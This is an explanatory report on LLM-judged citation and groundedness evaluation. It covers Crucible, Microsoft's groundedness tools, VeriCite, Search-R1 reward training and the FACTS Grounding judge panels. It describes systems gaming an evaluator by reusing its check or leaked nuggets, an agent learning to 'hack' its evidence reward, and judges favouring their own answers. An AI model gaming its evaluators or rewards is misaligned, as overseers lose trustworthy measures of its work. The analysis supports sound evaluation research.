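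AutoARGUE then asks a language model, Llama 3.3 70B, two kinds of yes/no question about each sentence of the report: whether the cited document supports the sentence, and whether the sentence correctly answers a nugget. The report's *citation support* is the share of citations that pass, and its *nugget recall* is the share of nuggets that it answers.

A developer can run the citation check in advance because it needs only a sentence and the cited document, both of which the system has. The nugget check is harder to run in advance because the organisers keep the nuggets secret.

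### How Crucible writes one

Crucible starts by guessing the nuggets. It searches the collection and has a model (also Llama 3.3 70B) summarise each document it finds, then write questions and answers from the summaries. It merges duplicates and keeps the best 20.

Crucible then splits the documents into chunks of about 1,000 characters and looks for passages that answer each question. The model copies out each passage it finds and condenses it into one sentence, and the system records the model's confidence. For each question, the sentence with the highest confidence goes into the report, with its source document as the only citation. In the Roundup report, Crucible wrote a sentence to answer its own question about how many cases Bayer, Roundup's maker, had lost. The sentence also mentioned what the plaintiffs alleged, so it answered the official nugget too.

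Crucible applies the citation filter just before it selects sentences. The filter runs AutoARGUE's check on every candidate, with the same prompt and model, and drops the ones that fail. A question often has several candidates from different passages, so another can replace one that fails. Like a system with retries, Crucible gets several chances to produce a sentence that the judge accepts.

### Scores with the filter

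The main experiment used 19 report requests from a 2024 TREC task with ten million documents in Chinese, Russian and Farsi, all with English translations. Dietz and colleagues chose the task because people had written all the nuggets without help from a language model. The filter raised citation support by 18% to 20%, depending on report length. A second filter, which required the source passage to answer one of Crucible's own questions, increased the gain to between 24% and 33%.

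These figures are affected by a software bug that left the instructions out of Crucible's writing prompts, so the model had only the names and descriptions of the fields to fill in. *Incorporating Q&A Nuggets into Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Dietz, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger effect with corrected prompts. With checks on both citations and nuggets, citation support rose from 0.595 to 0.932. With three other ways of choosing the documents, it rose from 0.64–0.67 to 0.83–0.96.

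The filter changes which system looks best. BulletPoints, one of the top systems from the 2024 task, had a citation support of 0.835. Crucible was 24 points behind BulletPoints without the filter and 10 points ahead with it.

The filtered reports should have scored 1.0 with a deterministic judge, so some verdicts probably changed between runs. The filter may also have checked each sentence against the extracted passage, while AutoARGUE used the cited document.

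The scores alone don't show whether the filter made the reports more grounded. After reading some of them, Dietz and colleagues believed that the original citations had mostly been correct, and that the filter favoured sentences whose sources stated the point more clearly. In that case, AutoARGUE was wrong to reject most of the 40% of citations it rejected in the unfiltered reports. The filter would then have replaced grounded sentences that the judge rejects with grounded sentences that it accepts, raising citation support by 34 points with little change in grounding. They give no counts from this reading, and they say that circularity may well explain the near-perfect scores.

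### Knowing the expected facts

*Insider Knowledge* also tested what happens if a developer knows the official nuggets. The researchers gave them to Crucible in place of its own guesses, and nugget recall rose by 44% to 59%. With AutoARGUE's filters added, all four measures came out between 0.97 and 0.99. (The other two were the number of nuggets per sentence and the share of sentences that answer a nugget.)

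Dietz and colleagues do not regard these scores as a real achievement, because they gave the system the answers on purpose to see how high the scores would go. They still consider this the most serious threat they studied, because a system might guess the nuggets without a leak. Crucible guessed at least one exactly, a question about how much a court had ordered Bayer to pay Dewayne Johnson. Guessing should be easier on benchmarks where a language model proposes the nuggets and people only remove the bad ones.

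When the nuggets stayed secret, though, the evaluator's prompts helped much less with nugget recall, because Crucible could use them only to check its sentences against its own guesses at the nuggets. In the corrected experiment, nugget recall fell slightly with the filters on, from 0.584 to 0.562. Keeping the nuggets secret therefore gave the recall score some protection, but the citation score had nothing comparable.

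### Automatic and human scores at TREC 2025

The team then entered Crucible in TREC 2025, which had new requests. In the RAGTIME track, systems wrote reports based on news stories in Arabic, Chinese, English and Russian, and AutoARGUE produced the first citation scores. In the RAG track, systems answered long questions from a collection of English documents, and people judged whether the citations supported the sentences.

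*Insider Knowledge* reports that the filter raised citation support in RAGTIME from 0.83 to 0.99. The filtered versions of Crucible all scored between 0.97 and 0.99, so AutoARGUE could not distinguish them. In the RAG track, human judges scored three versions at 0.59, 0.69 and 0.80. Dietz and colleagues conclude that the filter exposed a weakness in AutoARGUE.

All three versions with human scores had the citation filter, so comparing the scores doesn't measure the filter's effect. Dietz, Li and colleagues describe how the versions differed in *HLTCOE Evaluation Team at TREC 2025*. The lowest-scoring version had only the citation filter. The middle one also dropped sentences that didn't answer one of Crucible's questions. The highest-scoring version had both filters and a different writing prompt, which gave the model the question without the expected answer. The team suspects that a model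 shown the expected answer sometimes writes it into the sentence even if the passage doesn't support it.

In RAGTIME, the matching versions scored 0.922, 0.912 and 0.921 with AutoARGUE, and the unfiltered version scored 0.778. All four scores are lower than those in *Insider Knowledge*, where the unfiltered version scored 0.83. The two sets of scores would agree if one request in 16 had scored zero and *Insider Knowledge* had left it out, though neither paper mentions this.

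Losing the spread matters to a developer choosing between these versions. In the RAG track, the prompt without the expected answer had the best citations but covered less of what people wanted in the answer (0.48, compared with 0.54 for the middle version). With human scores, the developer can see that one version is better grounded and the other more complete, and decide which matters more. If AutoARGUE gives both the same citation score, the developer sees only that the better-grounded version is less complete, and will probably drop it.

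The human scores also changed how Crucible compared with other teams' systems. In RAGTIME, every filtered version scored at least 0.88 with AutoARGUE, against a median of 0.77 for all submitted systems. In the RAG track, the version with only the citation filter scored 0.585, slightly below the median of 0.618.

These comparisons are still weak evidence that the judge caused the difference, because the documents, the requests and the measure also changed. The RAG track used a weighted score, while RAGTIME used a simple share of supported sentences. People also didn't judge any of the unfiltered versions in the RAG track, so we can't tell from its results whether the filter helped.

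### The same reports scored both ways

The RAGTIME organisers provided a better comparison by having people judge the reports that AutoARGUE had scored. *Overview of the TREC 2025 RAGTIME Track* (Lawrie, MacAvaney and colleagues) gives both sets of scores for the shorter reports, which were limited to 2,000 characters. In the human scores, a sentence counted as supported only if every document it cited fully supported it.

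The comparison includes a version of Crucible with no filter and an otherwise identical version with the citation filter. The team's descriptions of these two runs, HLTCOE's *cru-ansR-bareconf-* (2025) and *cru-ansR-conf-* (2025), list the same model, documents, prompt and length limit. (HLTCOE is the Johns Hopkins centre where most of the team works.) The table also includes the RAG track's human scores for the versions with the same names.

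| Version of Crucible | RAGTIME, AutoARGUE | RAGTIME, human | RAG track, human |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 0.827 | 0.487 | not judged |
| Citation filter | 0.946 | 0.541 | 0.585 |
| Citation and nugget filters | 0.940 | 0.549 | 0.686 |
| Both filters, no expected answer in prompt | 0.961 | 0.559 | 0.798 |

The citation filter added about 12 points under AutoARGUE and 5 points under the human judges. It probably did make the reports better grounded, but AutoARGUE's score made the improvement look more than twice as large.

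The last three rows undercut part of the earlier argument. These versions were 21 points apart in the RAG track but less than 2 points apart when people judged them in RAGTIME, about as close as under AutoARGUE. So most of the contrast in *Insider Knowledge* seems to come from the difference between the tracks, and replacing AutoARGUE with human judges in RAGTIME would not have reproduced the 21-point gap.

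AutoARGUE's scores are less spread out than the human scores across all eight filtered versions that have both. AutoARGUE's range over 4 points, from 0.920 to 0.961, and the human scores range over 12, from 0.524 to 0.643. Leaving out one pair tied under AutoARGUE, the two sets of scores put 12 of the 27 pairs in the same order, which is no better than chance. The version with the best human score, which was also the best of any system in the track, ranked seventh of the eight under AutoARGUE.

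AutoARGUE did better over all the submitted systems. Its ranking by sentence support agreed with the human ranking on about five out of six pairs of systems (a tau of 0.66). A developer could therefore use it to tell a poor system from a good one, but not to choose between versions of Crucible that had already passed its check.

It could also mislead someone comparing Crucible with a different system. AutoARGUE gave the organisers' baseline 0.771, well below the 0.946 it gave Crucible with the citation filter. The human judges gave the baseline 0.550 and Crucible with the filter 0.541.

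AutoARGUE scored nearly every system much higher than human judges did, whether or not the system contained the filter. Even without the filter, AutoARGUE scored Crucible 34 points higher than human judges did, so circularity can't explain most of the gap for the filtered versions. Human judges could also call a sentence partly supported, which counted as a failure, but AutoARGUE had to answer yes or no and may have passed many of those sentences.

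The filter made AutoARGUE less useful for finding the remaining errors. By the human standard, about 51% of the sentences in the unfiltered reports weren't fully supported. AutoARGUE rejected 17% of all sentences, so even if every rejection was right, it caught only about a third of the unsupported ones. With the citation filter, about 46% of the sentences still weren't fully supported, but AutoARGUE rejected only 5%, so it caught at most an eighth of them. These figures are rough because the scores are averages over requests. As in any re-run, most of the remaining errors were ones the judge had already accepted.

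The human scores also have a serious flaw. The organisers needed 25,032 judgments of whether a document supported a sentence, but a mistake in assigning the work left them with only 17,071. GPT-5 Mini supplied the rest. Its precision and recall were both about 0.81 on 1,000 pairs that people had also judged, but Lawrie and colleagues found that it was very strict when filling the gaps, so the human scores in the table are probably too low. If every missing judgment had been "supported", the resulting ranking of systems would agree with the published one at a tau of only 0.48. The ranking therefore can't settle which of two close versions is better, and Lawrie and colleagues don't report whether the filter's 5-point gain was larger than chance would explain.

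### Is the filter worth keeping?

Dietz and colleagues recommend that future systems adopt the citation filter, although they built it to expose a fault in the evaluation. When they wrote *Insider Knowledge*, they had little evidence that the filter helped readers. They had picked two reports on the Roundup lawsuits and compared them informally. One came from the basic Crucible and the other from a version with AutoARGUE's filters and the official nuggets. The team disagreed about which report contained more relevant facts. Some liked the basic report's range of figures on court cases and settlements. The passages behind the other report named the people and companies more clearly, and one team member found that report's citations more faithful.

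Two reports on one topic can't establish much, especially since the readers had built the system and apparently knew which report was which. The second report also had the official nuggets, so its advantages may not have come from the citation filter.

The RAGTIME scores are better evidence, even though some labels are missing. Besides the 5-point gain in citations, the human score for nugget coverage rose from 0.144 to 0.155 with the filter, so there is no sign that the filter removed useful content. These results seem a good enough reason to keep the filter in a working system, as long as the developer doesn't take AutoARGUE's 12 points as the size of the benefit.

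The track overview is more optimistic. In it, Lawrie and colleagues conclude that citation accuracy is quickly becoming a solved problem for systems with reasonable checks. AutoARGUE's scores fit that conclusion, but in the human scores even the best system had only 64% of its sentences fully supported. GPT-5 Mini's strict labels may explain some of the shortfall, but they would have to explain nearly all of it for the problem to look solved.

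A system can get a near-perfect score from AutoARGUE without a filter. In *Crucible @ Rag4Reports*, Dietz and Yang left the filter out for a later competition because AutoARGUE would be scoring it, and they wanted to avoid scoring Crucible with its own check. One version of Crucible rewrote the passages it found and scored 0.684 for sentence support. Another copied them word for word and scored 0.965, presumably because a document nearly always supports a sentence taken directly from it. Leaving the filter out also meant that readers of the rewritten reports lost any benefit it would have given them.

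## Products and research systems that filter and score with one checker

Crucible's developers deliberately copied the evaluator's check to see how this would affect the scores. A company can accidentally use the same check in both its system and its evaluation if it switches on two features of one product. So can researchers who filter citations with an entailment model and developers who use a verifier as a reward in training.

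### Microsoft's filter and Microsoft's evaluator

Microsoft sells groundedness detection as part of Azure AI Content Safety, which screens text entering and leaving AI systems. Microsoft's *Groundedness detection* explains that the developer sends an answer with its source documents, and the service reports whether the documents support the answer. A fast mode gives only this verdict, and a slower one also explains which parts are ungrounded. An optional feature, still in preview, rewrites those parts. In one of Microsoft's examples, a customer asks for the current interest rate and the chatbot's draft gives 5%. The source reads "As of July 2024, the interest rate is 4.5%", so the service changes the answer to "The interest rate is 4.5%."

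Microsoft's Groundedness Pro evaluator, likewise in preview, also scores answers for developers testing a system. According to Microsoft's *Retrieval-Augmented Generation (RAG) evaluators*, it applies a strict definition of groundedness and runs on the Azure AI Content Safety service. The developer supplies a question, an answer and the context, and gets back true or false, with no parameters to set.

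So the filter and the evaluator share a service, but it is less clear whether they share a model. *Detect and Mitigate Ungrounded Model Outputs* (kenarcher, 2024), a Microsoft blog post from the detector's launch, described a custom model fine-tuned to decide whether a source entails a claim, refutes it or does neither. For Groundedness Pro, the evaluator guide mentions only "our service model".

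Microsoft's .NET reference page, *GroundednessProEvaluator Class*, gives a different account, in which the evaluator runs on the "Azure AI Foundry Evaluation service", uses an unnamed fine-tuned model, and returns a score from 1 to 5. In the source code, *GroundednessProEvaluator.cs*, the evaluator requests a task called "groundedness" from what the code calls the content safety service, again without naming a model.

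| | Runtime detection | Groundedness Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Service | Azure AI Content Safety | Azure AI Content Safety (evaluator guide) or Foundry Evaluation (.NET reference) |
| Model | Custom entailment model, as of 2024 | Fine-tuned, not named |
| Version | Not documented | Not documented |
| Threshold | Not documented | Not documented |
| Settings | Domain, task and mode | None |

(The catalogue entry, Microsoft's *Azure AI Content Safety*, does list "Version: 1", but for the whole service, including its filters for violence and hate speech.)

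The two features probably use the same model or close relatives, since Microsoft would have little reason to maintain two unrelated groundedness models under one service. But they may run with different settings. A developer can set the runtime detector to a medical or a generic domain, and to summaries or question answering. The evaluator's code sends data in a question-and-answer format and reads a result labelled "generic_groundedness", which suggests that it always uses the generic setting. If a hospital filters summaries with the medical setting, the evaluator might therefore give somewhat different verdicts on them. The model may also have changed since 2024, because kenarcher promised that it would "continuously improve".

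### Turning on both

A developer has to choose to filter and score with the same checker. An older settings page from Microsoft lists the built-in groundedness filter as off by default, and Microsoft offers it only for streamed answers in four regions. But the launch post recommends using one detector to test a system before launch, trigger a rewrite before the user sees an ungrounded statement, and check synthetic data before training a model on it.

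Suppose a bank has the service check and correct its chatbot's answers, then runs Groundedness Pro on a month of released answers. If both use the same model and settings, nearly every answer will pass, for the same reasons as in any re-run. In the interest-rate example, the customer asked for the current rate and the source gives the rate as of July 2024, but the correction dropped the date. By Rashkin and colleagues' "according to" test, the source doesn't support 4.5% as the rate today. Microsoft presents this correction as the expected outcome, so an evaluator that shares the detector's standard would presumably pass it.

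If some released answers fail the evaluation, the bank will have trouble telling why. The evaluator may be stricter than the filter, Microsoft may have updated one of the models, or the filter may not have run on those answers. To narrow down the cause, the bank could run the same few hundred drafts, including ones the filter rejected, through both the filter and the evaluator and count how often they disagree, though it still wouldn't know how often both are wrong.

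Microsoft also offers a plain Groundedness evaluator, for which the developer supplies the judge model. It scores answers from 1 to 5 and by default passes those that score at least 3. This is the better choice for a system that already uses the runtime filter, because the judge can be a different model from the filter's. But the evaluator guide describes it as a way to use "your own GPT models", so if the chatbot also runs on GPT, the judge will come from the same model family as the chatbot.

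The filter can also use GPT to explain its verdicts. Microsoft's Chinese-language quickstart, *快速入门:有据性检测(预览版)*, tells developers who want these explanations to connect their own GPT model. A bank that used one GPT model for the chatbot, the filter's explanations and the evaluator would lose much of the separation.

Databricks, which sells software for managing data and AI applications, makes it easier to use different models to write answers and to judge them. Databricks' *RetrievalGroundedness judge* describes a judge that reads a recorded run of an application and returns yes or no, with a list of the statements that the context does and doesn't support. It can grade test questions or records of earlier runs, so a developer could use it both before launch and to monitor live traffic. The judge uses a Databricks model by default, but the developer can substitute one from another provider.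 In the sample code, Claude Sonnet 4 or GPT-4o mini writes the answers and GPT-OSS 120B judges them.

Using this judge for both testing and monitoring isn't circular in itself, because it grades finished answers without removing any. It becomes circular if the developer also uses the judge to approve answers before release, or keeps tuning the prompt based on the judge's verdicts.

### Entailment models in citation research

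Academic work on citations has relied on entailment models for years, a history that *VeriCite* traces. People first scored citations by hand using Rashkin and colleagues' test, and AutoAIS then replaced them with an entailment model. ALCE, a 2023 benchmark, built on AutoAIS to measure citation recall (roughly, whether each statement has the support it needs) and citation precision (whether each citation contributes to that support). One of ALCE's baselines also used an entailment model to attach citations to finished answers. Entailment models therefore both chose and scored that baseline's citations, though the same model may not have done both.

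VeriCite filters with an entailment model called TRUE. TRUE checks the statements in the draft and the sentences that the writing model extracts from individual passages, and the writing model then combines whatever passes into a final answer. The paper evaluates these answers on four sets of questions, two of them from ALCE, and reports a combined score called Citation F1. It doesn't name the model that computed this score, but that model could well be TRUE too, since ALCE's measures rely on entailment.

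In *VeriCite*'s test with Llama 3 8B on ASQA, removing the filter lowered Citation F1 from 77.7 to 68.9 but barely changed answer correctness (41.63 with the filter, 41.59 without). If TRUE was also the scorer, part of the filter's 9-point gain may come from selecting statements that TRUE would also score as supported, as with Crucible's citation filter. *VeriCite* reports no human scores, so we can't tell how large that part is.

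A shared model wouldn't guarantee VeriCite a perfect score, because the final rewriting comes after the filter. With Gemma 2 as the writer, VeriCite scored 74.9 on ASQA, lower than the 77.7 Gemma 2 scored with a plain prompt asking for citations. On the other three sets of questions, VeriCite beat every baseline with every writer.

The researchers also compared three verifiers on 200 ASQA questions, with Llama 3 8B writing all the answers.

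| Verifier | Citation F1 | Answer correctness |
|---|---|---|
| TRUE | 80.1 | 36.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79.2 | 37.0 |
| Llama 3 8B, checking its own answers | 73.0 | 35.8 |

If TRUE did the scoring, its one-point lead over DeepSeek-R1 means little. The comparison between DeepSeek-R1 and Llama is more useful, because neither is likely to have been the scorer. Llama, checking its own answers, did 6 points worse than DeepSeek-R1. That is some evidence against self-checking with a small model, but DeepSeek-R1 is much larger, so the test can't show whether Llama did worse because the answers were its own or because it is a weaker verifier in general.

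### A verifier as a training reward

In reinforcement learning, a model produces many answers, a program or another model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. If the scorer is a grounding verifier, the trained model may not need a filter, because it has learned to write answers the verifier accepts.

Using the verifier as a training reward can go wrong in much the same way as filtering. Suppose 100 of a model's 1,000 claims are ungrounded, and the verifier catches 80 of them but always misses the other 20. Training may remove the 80, which is an improvement, but the verifier will then pass every claim, including the 20 ungrounded ones. The reward does nothing to discourage that kind of mistake, and training may even make it more common if it is an easy way to earn the reward.

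Zhou, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Correctness*, used a verifier to train Search-R1, a search agent that alternates between reasoning and searching before it answers. The original agent had learned only from whether its final answers were right. In one case, a search result stated that a banker was the son of Samuel Sachs and Louisa Goldman, and the agent then wrote that it had found nothing about Louisa Goldman's husband. Zhou and colleagues wanted to reward reasoning that makes proper use of the search results. Their full reward was

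$$R = R_{\text{correct}} + 0.05\,R_{\text{evidence}} + 0.02\,R_{\text{answer}}$$

where $R_{\text{correct}}$ depends on whether the final answer matches the reference answer, $R_{\text{evidence}}$ on whether the reasoning takes account of the search results, and $R_{\text{answer}}$ on whether the final answer appears in the reasoning just before it.

A *reward model* supplied the evidence verdicts. To build it, the researchers had Claude 3.7 Sonnet label 27,000 pieces of Search-R1's reasoning, then fine-tuned a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on 24,000 of those labels. The reward model matched Claude's labels on 90% of the other 3,000 pieces.

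Zhou and colleagues write that they designed the evaluation to limit circularity by using a newer model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, as the judge. But this applies only to the first part of the paper, which grades existing agents that had never trained on the reward model. For the later experiments, they report using the reward model for both training and evaluation, so the newly trained agents' evidence scores appear to come from the model that rewarded them.

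By that measure, the average score over seven sets of questions rose from 0.608 for the original Search-R1 to 0.697 for an agent trained on correct answers and the evidence reward. An agent trained without the evidence reward, on $R_{\text{correct}}$ and $R_{\text{answer}}$ alone, reached 0.652. So about half of the gain appeared in an agent that had never trained on the reward model's verdicts. The other half could come from better use of evidence or from reasoning fitted to this particular reward model's scoring.

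One experiment shows why the reward model's score is a poor guide by itself. The researchers normally introduced the evidence reward only after the first pass through the training data. When they applied it from the start, the evidence score rose further, to 0.766, but the share of correct answers fell from 44.7% to 43.3%. They say the agent learned to "hack" the reward, and they preferred the version with the lower evidence score. They could detect the problem because they had reference answers, which don't depend on the reward model. By that measure, the preferred version was correct slightly more often than the original Search-R1 (44.7% against 43.1%), though an agent can answer correctly and still use the evidence poorly.

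Zhou and colleagues could also have Claude 4.5 grade the trained agents. That would only partly separate the grader from the reward model, which learned from Claude 3.7. The two Claude models agreed on 91.5% of the 3,000 test labels. When Claude 3.7 labelled the same examples again, it matched 92.0% of its first labels, so on this task switching to the newer version changed the labels little more than rerunning the old one did.

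High agreement would not be a problem if both models were nearly always right, so one of the researchers checked by labelling 100 of the test examples by hand. Claude 3.7 disagreed with the human labels on 15 and Claude 4.5 on 13. If those errors were unrelated, the two models would agree about 76% of the time. To agree 91.5% of the time, they would have to be wrong together on about 10 examples in every 100, which is most of each model's errors. This is a rough estimate from a small sample, and some of the "errors" may be mistakes in the human labels.

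The models also share a prompt, which may explain some of the errors they have in common. Under this prompt, they judge only whether the reasoning "considers" the retrieved information. The agent that overlooked Louisa Goldman's husband had begun by summarising the search results, so a judge could reasonably decide that it had considered them, although Zhou and colleagues present the case as a failure. A judge from another company might make the same mistake if it were given the same prompt.

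The reward model did best on the 100 hand-labelled examples, matching the human on 91. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the roughly 50 matches expected by chance, was 0.819. This is the paper's only evidence on the reward model's accuracy that doesn't come from Claude, and it suggests that the model had learned a sensible standard. But with so few examples, the true agreement could be anywhere from about 84% to 95%, so the reward model may be no better than the Claude models. The paper also doesn't separate false passes from false flags, and false passes are the errors that an agent can learn to exploit.

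The larger problem is that the 100 examples came from the original Search-R1, before any training on the reward model. An agent trained on the reward model's verdicts may write differently, and the reward model may be less accurate on the new text. Its agreement with Claude 4.5 already varied between existing agents. On one set of questions, agreement was 88% for the original Search-R1's reasoning but only 73% for reasoning from a variant trained with an extra reward for correct formatting. The reward model was also more lenient than Claude on that variant, passing 34% of the reasoning while Claude passed 24%. Hand-labeling another 100 examples of reasoning from the newly trained agents would have been a better test of whether the gain was real.

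## Judges from several developers in FACTS Grounding

The two Claude models that labelled Search-R1's reasoning came from one developer and seemed to share most of their errors. The natural remedy is to use a judge from another company, or several judges from different companies. FACTS Grounding, a Google DeepMind benchmark, uses such a panel. Google DeepMind has also published each judge's error rates, so we can work out how much the panel helps.

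### How the benchmark scores an answer

*The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (Jacovi, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes 1,719 tasks. Each gives the model a document, a request about it and an instruction to answer using only that document. The documents cover medicine, law, technology, finance and retail, and average about 2,500 tokens (words or parts of words), with a maximum of 32,000. In one task, the user asks how robots that clean skyscraper windows work and what they mean for current window cleaners. The organisers keep half of the tasks private so that developers can't train on them.

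The judging has two stages, and in one of them the judges decide whether the answer serves the request, because a model could otherwise avoid ungrounded claims by saying almost nothing. For example, a model asked for the main advantages and disadvantages of wind energy might reply that wind energy is clean but has some challenges. A source report would support that sentence, but the user learns nothing from it. The benchmark disqualifies an answer only if every judge finds it inadequate.

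In the other stage, each judge decides whether the document supports the whole answer. One unsupported claim fails an answer of any length. A system's score is the share of its answers that pass, averaged over the judges.

The original judges were Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. To choose prompts for them, Jacovi and colleagues tried seven templates on about 400 answers that people had labelled. GPT-4o accepted 98% of the ungrounded answers with one template and 18% with another, but with the stricter template it also rejected 39% of the grounded ones. For each judge, the researchers kept the template with the best *macro-F1*, which averages an F1 score for grounded answers and one for ungrounded answers. A judge that accepts everything does badly on this measure, even if most answers are grounded.

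With the chosen templates, the three judges still accepted between 32% and 56% of the ungrounded answers, presumably in part because they judged whole answers. A judge could check nine claims correctly, miss the tenth and get the verdict wrong. These rates aren't directly comparable with false-pass rates for single claims.

### The judges' preference for their own answers

Jacovi and colleagues used three judges mainly because earlier research had found that models favor their own outputs when judging. They report that their judges rated their own outputs higher than those of other models, by 3.23% on average. They don't explain how they calculated this figure.

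The published scores allow a rough check of the 3.23% figure. The three judges also competed in the benchmark, and each scored its own answers and those of the other two, giving nine scores. On average, the judges gave their own answers 82.9% and each other's answers 80.9%. This two-point difference is smaller than 3.23% but in the same direction. Every model and every judge has the same weight in both averages, so a strong model or a lenient judge can't produce the difference by itself.

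The judges differed much more in strictness. On those three sets of answers, Gemini 1.5 Pro gave an average score of 89% and GPT-4o gave 74%. This difference matters less for the ranking, because every judge scores every system.

A panel also lets outsiders test for favouritism. Google runs the benchmark, and its models took the first three places in the original results. But Gemini models also took the top two places when GPT-4o was the only judge, so a Gemini judge's preference for Gemini answers can't fully explain the ranking.

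### Version 2

*The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) kept the tasks but replaced the judges. The panel now consists of Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5, with a slightly modified prompt, and no longer includes an Anthropic model.

The researchers tested the new judges on 320 answers with human labels, 252 of them grounded and 68 not. The table compares both panels and a hypothetical judge that accepts every answer.

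| Judge | Grounded answers rejected | Ungrounded answers accepted | Verdicts correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version 1: Gemini 1.5 Pro | 5% | 56% | 87% |
| Version 1: GPT-4o | 17% | 32% | 81% |
| Version 1: Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 11% | 45% | 83% |
| Version 1: accepts everything | 0% | 100% | 85% |
| Version 2: Gemini 2.5 Flash | 17% | 51% | 76% |
| Version 2: GPT-5 | 27% | 32% | 72% |
| Version 2: accepts everything | 0% | 100% | 79% |

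Both new judges were right less often than the imaginary one. They are still more useful, because it would give every system 100%.

The old and new panels were tested on different answers, so the new judges' worse results don't show that they are worse judges. On the version 2 answers, Gemini 1.5 Pro with the original prompt accepted 58 of the 68 ungrounded ones. It still had the highest accuracy of any judge tested, 81%, which is further evidence that accuracy is a poor measure of a judge when most answers are grounded.

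In the scores published in December 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro came first with 74.2%. The two judges, Gemini 2.5 Flash (69.9%) and GPT-5 (69.6%), came second and third, followed by Gemini 3 Pro (69.0%). Claude Opus 4.5 scored 62.1%, GPT-5.1 50.0% and OpenAI's o3 36.2%.

These scores aren't the share of answers that are grounded. If the judges made errors at the rates in the table on every system, a perfectly grounded system would score about 78% and a system with no grounded answers would score 42%. A ten-point difference in grounding would then change the score by less than four points. On that assumption, Gemini 2.5 Pro's 74.2% would correspond to about 90% grounded answers, ignoring disqualifications.

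The assumption can't be quite right, because o3 scored below 42%. Disqualified answers may explain part of the low score, but in version 1 they lowered scores by only 1% to 5%. More likely, the judges were stricter with o3's answers than with the test answers. If error rates vary that much between systems, some of the gaps on the leaderboard may come from the judges' errors.

### What averaging does

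Averaging over a panel reduces the effect of one judge's bias towards its own answers. If GPT-5 rated its own answers three points too high and Gemini 2.5 Flash rated them fairly, GPT-5's final score would be 1.5 points too high. In version 1, each of the three companies had a judge, so their advantages roughly cancelled out. Version 2 has no Anthropic judge, so Anthropic's models would get no such advantage. But GPT-5 beat Claude Opus 4.5 by 7.5 points, and a 1.5-point advantage would explain only a small part of that gap.

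Averaging does not correct errors that all the judges make. Suppose two judges each accept 10% of the ungrounded claims. Their average acceptance rate is also 10%, whether they accept the same claims or different ones. Adding more such judges would make the score steadier, but it would still be too high by the same amount.

To catch more errors, a system has to combine the verdicts on each claim, for example by rejecting a claim if either judge rejects it. (This also adds up the judges' false flags.) An ungrounded claim then gets through only if both judges miss it. If each misses a share $p$ and the correlation between their misses is $\rho$, the share that both miss is

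$$p^2 + \rho\,p(1-p)$$

A correlation of 0 means that the judges' misses are unrelated, and 1 means that the judges always miss the same claims. If $p$ is 10%, each judge misses 100 out of 1,000 ungrounded claims. With no correlation, both judges miss 10 of the 1,000 claims, or 1%. With a correlation of 0.5, both miss 55, because 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.09 = 5.5%.

The judges in version 2 of FACTS Grounding have higher miss rates. Of the 68 ungrounded answers, Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted 35 and GPT-5 accepted 22. If their misses were unrelated, they would both have accepted about 11 of the same answers. With a correlation of 0.5, that overlap would be about 19, and it can't be more than 22. Cheng and colleagues don't report the overlap, but anyone with the individual verdicts could count it.

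### Evidence from multiple-choice questions

Two large studies from 2025 examined whether models make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) used answers from two public leaderboards, one with 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions and the other with 349 models on 12,032. When two models were both wrong on the first leaderboard, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. On the second, where most questions had ten options, the figures were 42% and 13%.

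With other factors held equal, models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often, by about 2 points on the first leaderboard and 7 on the second. More accurate models also agreed more, even if they came from different companies. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer in 99.87% of the cases where both were wrong. Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between the two.

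These percentages measure how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong, so they can't go into the formula above, which requires how often both are wrong. On a yes-or-no question, two wrong models always give the same answer. Random choice is also a low baseline, because some wrong options are more tempting than others.

In a second experiment, closer to the problem of judging, Kim and colleagues used one model's answers as the key for marking the others. The judge marked a wrong answer as right whenever it had made the same mistake, so models weaker than the judge scored too high. Stronger models scored too low because they lost points wherever they were right and the judge was wrong. Scores were often inflated most for models from the judge's own company.

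*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) tested whether judges favour models whose mistakes resemble their own. Nine judges marked 39 models' free-text answers to difficult questions without an answer key. The researchers also gave the models the same questions in multiple-choice form, and used those answers to measure how far each model's mistakes overlapped with the judge's, beyond the overlap expected by chance given their accuracies.

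Every judge gave higher marks to models that resembled it. Some of this was deserved, since capable models tend to resemble capable judges. After Goel and colleagues controlled for accuracy, the correlation between similarity and marks was still 0.35 to 0.65. For example, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B marked as correct 71% of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B and 67% of those from Llama 3.1 70B. In the multiple-choice test, the small Qwen model got 41% right and the Llama model 51%.

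In a separate comparison of 130 models, Goel and colleagues found that the mistakes of more accurate models overlapped more, even when the models came from different developers. They warn that this could undermine juries of LLMs. However, the judges in their study had to rely on their own knowledge, and a judge given the source passage might be less affected by gaps in its knowledge.

### Evidence from 2026

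*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) has the task closest to a grounding check. Nine models from seven companies read a short text and a statement, then decided whether the text entailed the statement, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had labelled each example, and Kohli took the majority label as correct. On the main set of 1,000 examples, the average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.39. If two judges each missed 10% of ungrounded claims and their misses had that correlation, about 4.5% of ungrounded claims would get past both. This estimate is rough because Kohli's figure includes every kind of error, false flags as well as false passes.

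Kohli also converts the correlation into a number of "effective" votes. For $k$ judges with average correlation $\bar\rho$, it is

$$\frac{k}{1+(k-1)\bar\rho}$$

which gives 2.2 for the nine judges. With a correlation of 0.39, even an unlimited number of judges would never exceed 2.6. The panel's majority vote was right 72.0% of the time and its best member 71.8%. All nine agreed on 319 examples, and on those they were wrong 9.1% of the time. If their errors had been unrelated, they would have been wrong about 0.02% of the time.

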